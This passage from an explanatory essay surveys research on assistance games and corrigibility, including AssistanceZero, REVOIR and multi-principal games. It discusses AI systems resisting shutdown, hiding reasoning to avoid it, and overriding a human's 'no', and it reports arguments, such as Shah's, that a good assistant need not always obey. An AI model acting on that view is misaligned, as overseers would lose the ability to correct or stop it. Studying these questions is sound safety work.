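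They disagreed about small errors too. Alexander had argued that a machine whose utility function is only 0.1% wrong would resist shutdown just as the paperclip machine does. Russell pointed out that people would still get at least 99.9% of the achievable value, "probably way better than their own unaided efforts". Both claims can be true, since a machine might resist shutdown and still do people a great deal of good. But Russell measures the error by how good the outcome is, which assumes that a small error does little harm, the very point in dispute. A utility function could match the human's on nearly every choice she has made and still give its highest score to a future she would hate.

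Alexander had also suggested that assistance games only move the problem up a level, because designers who no longer have to write down human preferences correctly must still write down the rule for inferring them. Russell replied that, by this argument, writing a correct algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number would be no progress towards finding it. Yudkowsky agreed that assistance games were progress towards a sovereign, because a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he saw no progress towards a machine that people can shut down. The sovereign wouldn't let anybody fix a flaw in its rule, though it wouldn't need correcting if the rule were perfect.

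Astral Codex Ten concludes that the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky depends on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected. Russell is right if it couldn't, and Yudkowsky is right if it could. This identifies the danger, but it is too generous to Russell on shutdown, because in the hotel example a machine with a good model and an easy way to learn still overrides a "no".

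### Should a good assistant always obey?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who used to work at CHAI, accepts that even a well-specified assistant wouldn't always let people turn it off, and he thinks this is fine. If a toddler in a temper wishes its parents were dead, parents who care about the toddler won't grant the wish. He also accepts that the assistant effectively ends up with a fixed objective. In his view, people distrust fixed objectives because they expect designers to get them wrong, whereas an assistant would work very hard to get its objective right. With billions of years ahead of it, it could reasonably take a thousand years to learn a single fact about human preferences, if there was more than a one-in-a-million chance that knowing it would double the value of the future.

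Shah concedes that assistance games might have very narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong model of humans could produce a slightly wrong utility function, and that might be enough for a catastrophe. He agrees that the margins are narrower if people can't switch the machine off. He is less sure that a small mistake would produce a machine that treats murder as acceptable, given how much evidence there is that people don't want to be murdered. That evidence is clearest in what people say. Their everyday actions reveal little about how they would rank distant futures, so he would have the machine learn from what people say as well as what they do.

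Thorstad (2026) makes a related case for deference in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An urgent request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so a machine that receives one should take that possibility much more seriously. A machine that ignored the request would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him.

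The hotel machine that starts by giving a bad booking zero probability is confused in this way, while the one that starts at 1% needs only three refusals to change its conclusion. The danger of fully updated deference therefore depends on which of the two a real machine would resemble. Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect the first. That seems fair for an argument that catastrophe is likely, but a designer who relies on the off switch as a last resort needs some assurance that the machine will be like the second.

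### Corrigibility without uncertainty

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 don't rely on uncertainty about preferences to make a machine accept shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* rewards each action according to what that action would achieve if the machine could refuse all changes to its goal, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The machine then has no reason to block a change, whatever its original goal was. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks the machine's separate utility functions so that waiting for the human and keeping the switch working always outweigh the task. Benavoli and colleagues keep uncertainty for ordinary decisions but give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley would train machines to have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, which removes the motive for resisting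 shutdown. Thorstad objects that a lot of useful work could be lost, because such a machine would choose at random between a short run and a long one even when the long one would achieve far more. *Corrigibility Transformation* avoids this loss in theory. It has worked in simple grid worlds and, through prompts alone, made language models much less likely to hide their reasoning to avoid shutdown.

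## Can assistance games be built with today's AI?

An assistance game specifies how a machine should reason, but developers no longer write a machine's reasoning by hand. They adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well in training, and the network may arrive at that behaviour in many ways. This is Shah's main reason for not working on assistance games, although he thinks well of the framework. For the safety argument to apply, the trained network itself would have to keep track of what people might want and narrow the possibilities by observing them. Training constrains only what the network does on the training examples, and only some of the networks that do well on those examples would reason this way.

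In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell answered that the objection applies only to systems based purely on deep learning. He said that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is essentially an old-fashioned program that searches through possible moves. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train such systems to pursue simple goals, or at least to appear to, in artificial worlds whose rules the programmers know, but he doubted that this would be true of a machine with general intelligence. He added that programmers can reward a system for what a webcam shows but don't know how to make it pursue actual paperclips. Directing a system toward human preferences is even harder, because no camera shows them.

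### The cost of planning

Even a machine that reasons explicitly has a great deal to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that an assistance game can be turned into a planning problem for a single agent. But the human's actions depend on her preferences, which the planner can't observe, so it has to choose a rule that gives her action for each preference she might have. If she has k possible actions and n possible preferences, there are kⁿ such rules, and the planner has to combine each of them with each of the machine's own actions.

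Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid this problem in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their test game, the human wants one of several recipes, and at each step both players add one ingredient or nothing. With two ingredients, each player has three options. At each step, the 2016 method must consider 3² × 3 = 27 combinations if there are two recipes, and 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 if there are six. Their method uses the fact that the human knows which recipe she wants. The machine's plan specifies its response to each of her possible actions, so it can work out her best action for each recipe and discard every other rule for choosing her actions. That leaves only the machine's own three actions to consider, however many recipes there are.

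The older method took about 4 seconds to solve the game with two recipes and 395 seconds with three, and it ran out of memory with four. The new method solved it with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. It also allows for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the machine has an accurate model of how her choices depend on each option's value to her.

Malik and colleagues used the faster method to study larger games and found that good play involves teaching the machine. A human who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants the sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, which would be pointless if she were cooking alone but lets the machine infer that she isn't making soup. When simulated humans taught this way, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if the human sometimes made mistakes. When the human cooked as if she were alone, the pair made the right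 meal about 70% of the time, or about 40% if she also made mistakes.

The new method still had to evaluate every possible preference separately, so large preference spaces remained out of reach. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) shows how hard the general problem is. It gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for games that the two players repeat many times. Over time, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows moderately with the number of possible preferences, so the algorithms are little help if that number is astronomical. The machine in these repeated games also sees the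 reward after each round, which the original game rules out.

Some games are much easier, such as those in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), where the human can reveal her goal with a single action. In one example, the two players are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The next block has to go at the side for the first shape, but can go at the side or on top for the second. Suppose the human wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A machine that assumes she is acting as she would if she were alone will treat that move as twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. If it initially gave the first shape a probability below one third, it will still think the second more likely, and it will build the wrong shape whatever she does. A machine that expects her to teach infers that she would have put the block on top if she had wanted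 the second shape, so it concludes that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac call this machine corrigible, but they mean that her actions can steer it, not that it would accept being switched off.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used learned approximations instead of exact solutions. Their game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human sees the blueprint of a house, so the machine has to work out the design from what she builds and breaks. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change. The 11 × 10 × 10 grid and ten types of block, counting air, allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

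Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't plan ahead. Early in training, most of the blocks the machine placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best of many variants built only 7% of the house. That variant rewarded the machine only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the machine might get more reward by stopping the human from acting so that it could act in her place.

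AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It is based on AlphaZero, which chooses a move by simulating what could follow. AlphaZero can do this because the rules of Go determine the next position and the winner. In the building game, what happens next depends on the human, and the reward depends on a house the machine can't see. So the network learns to give probabilities for the human's next action and for the type of block that belongs at each location. The search uses these predictions to simulate the human's moves and to estimate the reward for the machine's moves. During training, the program has access to the true house and can use it to correct the network's predictions.

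This partly answers Shah, since the designers gave the network an explicit output for what the human might want and trained that output to be accurate. But Laidlaw and colleagues also ran the finished machine without the search, letting the network choose actions directly, and it did just as well. In that mode the machine doesn't use its predictions about the house to choose actions, so they are a less reliable guide to why it acts as it does.

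The machine also needed a simulated human to train with. The researchers recorded five people playing 18 games and compared eight human models. After five minutes, real people had built 42% of the house on average. Models that assumed near-optimal play had built 96% or 97%, and models that only imitated the recordings had built between 13% and 18%. The best model, which combined imitation with search, had built 44%. Machines trained with the near-optimal models were the least helpful, so a poor human model made the machine less useful even in a game where the only thing to learn was the shape of a house.

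Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two machines trained more like today's commercial systems. One predicted what the human would do next, as a code-completion tool does. The other began in the same way and then learned to imitate an expert helper, which is also the first stage in training most chatbots. These are the results with the best simulated human:

| Helper | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the machine |
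|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| predicts the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison leaves out the next stage of chatbot training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs. The researchers thought single moves, such as a step to the left, would be too hard to rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, the method developers use.

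Sixteen people then did a practice round and each built a house four times: alone, with the imitating machine, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and the researchers didn't tell them which helper was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the imitating machine 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

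That is the closest the study comes to testing deference, since the game has no off switch. The conditions were favourable because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the machine's prior was roughly right.

### Asking questions in plain language

Most requests don't come with a blueprint, and nobody can list everything a user might mean. REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, introduced in September 2026, gets around this by writing the possibilities in ordinary language. It needs no training, because it is a program that runs an existing language model through these steps:

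1. The model writes several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores serve as probabilities.
2. It drafts some questions, simulates the answers a user would give under each guess, and estimates how much better its next action would be once it had the answer.
3. It asks the best question if the expected improvement is worth more than the cost to the user of reading and answering it. Otherwise it acts.

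This is the calculation from the hotel example, with a penalty for each question. REVOIR can also allow for the possibility that the user may correct it afterwards. If she could cancel the hotel for free, the machine might do just as well to book it and see whether she objects.

In one test, simulated users asked questions with several possible meanings. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two rival methods that also tracked uncertainty gave answers nearly as good as REVOIR's, but they asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many clarifying questions. In a comparison that used a smaller model and let users correct wrong answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method.

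The other test involved cooking in a simulated household for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. After seeing examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% of a new user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44%, though it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. A machine that always asked reached about 50%, so which questions were asked mattered more than how many.

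REVOIR keeps its uncertainty in a list of weighted sentences that people can read. But the language model writes these guesses, scores them and predicts the user's answers, so the list is only as accurate as the model is about people. The method also looks only one question ahead, and language models played all the users in the tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call testing with real people an important next step.

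Language models ask much less by default. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle task in which a human sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 similar pieces to place. They replayed recorded instructions to three OpenAI models, all since superseded. When the models saw the pieces as images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instruction turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. When they had written descriptions instead, the figures were 1.6%, 8.8% and 23.8%, respectively. The models had good reason to ask more often, since GPT-4.1 chose the wrong piece in 47% of its placements from images.

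The models could partly gauge their own uncertainty. When the researchers asked for probabilities, the models spread them more widely as the instructions became vaguer. But adding lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% and barely changed the stated uncertainty. This is a serious problem for an assistance game, because a machine that underestimates its uncertainty may act on a mistake instead of asking.

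Poelitz and colleagues also had 210 people judge recorded moves. Those who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones. If people approve wrong and right moves almost equally often, the machine in the off-switch game has no reason to wait for their approval. In another group, the AI described its piece precisely, and the researchers, who knew the right answers, added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong moves. People then accepted 36% of the wrong placements and 74% of the right ones. When the expressions of doubt were placed based on the model's own stated uncertainty, people accepted 50% of the wrong placements and 60% of the right ones.

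All these experiments measure helpfulness, and none tests whether a machine would accept being switched off. Companies also pursue helpfulness by other means. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. An assistance game similarly treats instructions as evidence, but the Model Spec is written guidance, not a prior that the model updates.

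### Where does the prior come from?

In the building game the prior came from a collection of houses, and in REVOIR it comes from whatever a language model generates. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) object in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that CIRL replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions. Behaviour alone can't show which reward function is right, because many fit the same behaviour. A reward function that gives every outcome zero, for example, fits anything a person does, since it makes every action equally good. The machine therefore depends on what its designers assume about people.

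Leike and colleagues also question the idea that the human knows her own reward function. If she could look it up, she could give it to the machine and they wouldn't need the game. Unlike people deciding how they want to live, the participants in the Minecraft study could look it up, because the blueprint was on their screens.

Russell answered the charge that learning preferences only moves the problem up a level with a comparison to square roots, in which he imagined proving the algorithm correct. The comparison has a weakness here, because anyone can check a square root by squaring it, but there is no agreed way to check a rule that infers preferences. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes spending a day rewriting an article while frowning and cursing at the keyboard, and asks whether that means he prefers to write and delete articles. A rule that equated his preferences with whatever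 most stimulates his brain's reward centres might imply that he wants heroin.

There may also be no correct answer for the rule to find. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not doubt about whether the person has one at all. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on a single scale, so if Berlin is right, no such function can completely represent a person's values. Spizzirri adds that an AI in wide use may change what those values mean. Someone who comes to trust an assistant may agree to things they would once have refused, and a machine that learned to look for explicit approval would count this as consent.

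The formal model can partly accommodate this objection, since Benavoli and colleagues' sequel already allows for options that a person can't compare. Spizzirri would answer that the machine still has to do one thing or another, and that its choice will favour one value over another without justification. But the same is true of a person who has to choose between liberty and equality. His argument is a reason for machines to leave such choices to people where they can, though he doubts that asking about every decision would be practical. It doesn't show that learning preferences is useless when people have clear ones, such as whether they can afford a hotel.

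### More than one human

When a machine serves several people, the players no longer share a single payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that learns from several people and then tries to maximise their combined welfare, while each of them cares only about their own. This gives people a reason to mislead the machine. Suppose two colleagues share the hotel assistant, and a booking is worth 10 to one and −20 to the other. The total is −10, so the machine shouldn't book. If the first colleague convinces it that the booking is worth 30 to them, the total appears to be 10 and the machine books.

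Fickinger and colleagues adapt a classic theorem about voting to show that this problem has no neat solution. They consider rules that involve no chance, in cases where people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the machine does afterwards. Such a rule can give everyone a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do only if it limits the machine to two possible outcomes or lets one person decide. In a simulation with two humans, one did best by demonstrating honestly with one partner, but gained by taking a misleading path with another whose preferences conflicted more with their own.

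Their partial remedy is to have people operate the machine themselves while it learns, and live with the results. Anyone who pretends to want something else then has to put up with getting it, so manipulation is worthwhile in fewer cases. This works less well when the learning period is short compared with the time the machine will spend acting on what it learned, because a person can then benefit for years from a brief pretence.
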